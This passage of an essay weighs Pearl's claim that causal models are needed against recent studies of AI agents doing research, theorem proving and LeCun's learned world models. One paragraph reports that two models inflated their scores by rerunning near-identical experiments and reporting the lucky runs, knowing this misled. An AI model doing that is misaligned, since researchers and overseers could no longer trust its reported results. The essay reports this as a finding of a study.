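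Jaffe and Sherburn measure how much computing human experts and AI models need to reach the same score. If the best expert takes 40 hours and a model takes 20, the model is twice as efficient. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient. A run cost about $280 with Opus 5.5 and about $9,100 with an expert.

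A side experiment bears more directly on Pearl because it tested how well models predict the unseen result of an action. The researchers gave models a description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores, and asked them to predict the new score. They measured errors relative to the usual change between consecutive scores. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61, while random variation between training runs makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. Models have now closed half of the gap between these two figures.

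In 2023, Pearl said that a learner without a causal model could infer nothing about a move it had not tried. The models' predictions about the experiments are far from perfect but much better than nothing. But the experiments were mostly variations on familiar methods, so a model could often rely on what people had written about similar ones.

Owen and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, set a harder task. They gave 3,000 hours of processor time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, without internet access, and asked them to invent a method for training language models. They measured the results against the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper that neither model had seen. The paper addresses a limitation of ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives a model a single number for each attempt, even when a program crashes and the error message contains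 much more information. In the paper's method, the model reads the message, works out what it should have written, and learns to write that without the message.

Neither model found anything comparable. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods, but its method made training much slower. At similar training times, and counting only the parts the task allowed, it achieved 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

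Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from lucky ones. Suppose a useless method leaves scores at 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between runs. The best of ten runs will typically score about 53, so reporting only that run makes the method seem to add three points. Transcripts show that both models knew this would make their scores misleading.

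Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training, but neither matched its results. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the method from memory and got the best score. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues took their questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to a conference but not yet published. The first question was how the "personas" of language models are structured and how to control them, and the second was how to detect a distribution shift when using networks like TabPFN. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each question, plus processor time and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

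They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped the good ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the network and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

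### Why the results differ

Better models explain only part of the difference. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote both rejected papers, scored 0.84 on TasteVal, so it was nearly as efficient there as the best experts. TasteVal leaves the programming to a second agent, but that doesn't seem to matter much, since Opus 4.8 scored 0.80 when it did everything itself.

A clear measure of progress probably matters more. An agent that sees a score after every experiment can keep what works and discard the rest. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the score and the scoring rule on four of their problems. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts could see the score when they worked. But the drop fits the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents had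 to judge for themselves whether a result was good enough. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the agents' drafts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

The human standards also differ. An expert with 40 hours of processor time can improve a known method but will rarely invent a new one. Jaffe and Sherburn used a language model to classify 540 AI-submitted solutions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions contained none either, and most of them combined existing methods. Owen and Bye, by contrast, compared their agents with an invention that had already succeeded, and nobody counts the human attempts that failed.

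The AI systems in all three studies handled uncertain evidence poorly. In TasteVal, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Pearl's argument predicts a different weakness, a failure to get from observations to the effects of actions. These agents could act as often as their budgets allowed, and they designed sensible interventions. They misjudged how much a result proved, when to abandon an idea and what was worth trying next. A defender of Pearl could reply that invention requires a model one can alter in imagination, as in his example of the telescope. The lack of inventions fits that view, but it also fits the simpler explanation that inventing a useful method is rare and takes a long time.

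These findings are also provisional. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Two members of the team say in a summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced them. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but stronger models have come out since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

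### Why proofs of theorems bear little on the causal question

The most striking achievements of 2026 were in mathematics. One concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of its work on the problem, in which an employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. The paper also warns that simple prompts can hide the human expertise involved in choosing the problem, training the model and checking the result.

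Mathematical proofs, however impressive, do not count against Pearl's claim. A proof's conclusion follows entirely from its axioms and definitions, so it has no gap of the kind that the Causal Hierarchy Theorem describes. There is no hidden confounder, and no one has to run a trial to find out what an action does.

Skill at proofs helps with causal inference once the assumptions have been supplied. In the hospital example, even a perfect mathematician given the table of patients and no assumptions about confounding could not prove whether the treatment helps or harms, because the missing information is about patients and doctors. Given a causal graph, finding the right formula would be a mathematical problem, and a system that proves hard theorems should be good at it.

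Proofs are more relevant to Darwiche's question and to Geffner's distinction between learners and solvers. A proof needs a long chain of exact steps, the kind of slow reasoning that Geffner thought learners could not provide alone. Language models learned much of this skill from examples and reward, but they also used search and proof-checking programs, so these results do not show that a single evaluation of a function can produce a proof.

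### Two readings of the record

On one reading, Pearl's claim still stands because nobody has tested it. His argument concerned a learner with only passive observations and no causal assumptions, but the systems that now do research learn from at least three richer sources.

The first is human text. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* points out that text describes actions and their consequences, so predicting the next word can teach a model how the world responds. A model has to predict the result of an action to continue "She dropped the glass on the stone floor, and it", and has to infer the action from its result to continue "The glass lay in pieces because she had".

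Models also learn from feedback on their own answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developers increasingly train them by reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Agents that run code also see what happens after each change they make, as in all three research studies.

This reading defends the claim by narrowing it. If hardly any leading system is the kind of learner that Pearl described, we cannot use the argument to predict what those systems will fail to do. The argument still explains why the source of a system's information matters. An agent can learn about programs by running code and about mathematics from feedback on proofs, but neither shows what a drug does to patients. To learn that, the agent has to rely on what people have written or on somebody running a trial.

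The other reading is practical. Pearl concluded that human-level AI needs a combination of data and models, and many readers took this to mean that engineers should build causal models into their systems. The developers of the leading language models did not do this, yet their systems design experiments, predict some of the results and usually recognise when a causal effect can be estimated. This makes it much less plausible that AI needed built-in causal models to get this far.

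Pearl's remark that language models summarise world models written by people suggests that people did supply causal models, in the form of text. Whether text counts as data or as a source of models is partly a matter of definition. But it matters in practice that no engineer had to translate medical knowledge into graphs before a language model could use it. The 2018 paper did not predict this route.

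A stronger reply is that human-level AI has not arrived, so something may still be missing. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including two newer ones, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results are consistent with Pearl's conclusion, but they do not show what is missing. A model might plan a project badly because of weak causal understanding, poor judgment, limited memory or a lack of suitable training.

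The two readings are compatible, because one is about the information a system needs and the other is about who has to turn that information into a model. Someone can accept that observations alone are not enough and still doubt that engineers must write the model themselves.

### LeCun's case for learned world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, agrees with Pearl that an intelligent system needs a model of what actions do, but wants machines to learn that model, mainly from video and other sensory data. He now chairs AMI Labs, a company developing this approach.

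In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun calls a world model a causal model because it predicts what an imagined action would lead to. A scientist could use one to run a virtual experiment and then check the result in the laboratory. An agent could specify a goal state and search for a sequence of actions that leads there, even in a situation new to it.

Predicting video is much harder than predicting text. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word, because there are finitely many. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable. In a film of a car driving past trees, a viewer can predict where the car will be but not how each leaf will move.

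LeCun's solution, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains two networks together. An encoder turns each input into a list of numbers that can omit unpredictable details, and a predictor computes the next list from the current one. The main danger is that the encoder could produce the same list for every input, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. Training therefore has to preserve as much information about the input as possible while dropping what cannot be predicted.

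LeCun thinks language models cannot do this job because they try to predict every detail of their input and lack a world model to plan with. He also thinks they fail on the endless number of unusual questions, because developers have to prepare them for each kind. He accepts that some systems generate many answers and select the best, but considers this a primitive form of search.

The objection about unusual questions looks too strong for written problems, since recent language models handle causal stories about invented systems roughly as well as those about familiar ones. A system also doesn't need a built-in planner to plan, since the Sokoban agents learned to plan from reward alone. LeCun's argument is more convincing for the physical world, because text often leaves out what physical tasks require, such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

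The theorem about observation also applies to LeCun's programme, since a system that only watches video cannot rule out hidden causes. LeCun distinguishes models that predict how the world will develop by itself from models that also take an action as input, and only the second kind is causal in this sense. To learn a causal model, a system needs recordings that include actions, or has to act itself. LeCun gives the example of babies about eight months old, who repeatedly throw toys from a high chair and watch them fall.

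Learning to predict also does not guarantee that a system finds the mechanism. LeCun uses astronomy to show how much a good representation helps, because the planets' strange backward movements make sense once one knows that the Earth also orbits the sun. But in experiments by Liu and colleagues, a network that saw many past positions learned the orbit's elliptical shape instead of the force, and this improved its predictions. An encoder that keeps whatever helps prediction could do the same. It would then predict well under familiar actions, but it might lack the separate parts for separate mechanisms that Pearl's account requires when someone changes one of those mechanisms.
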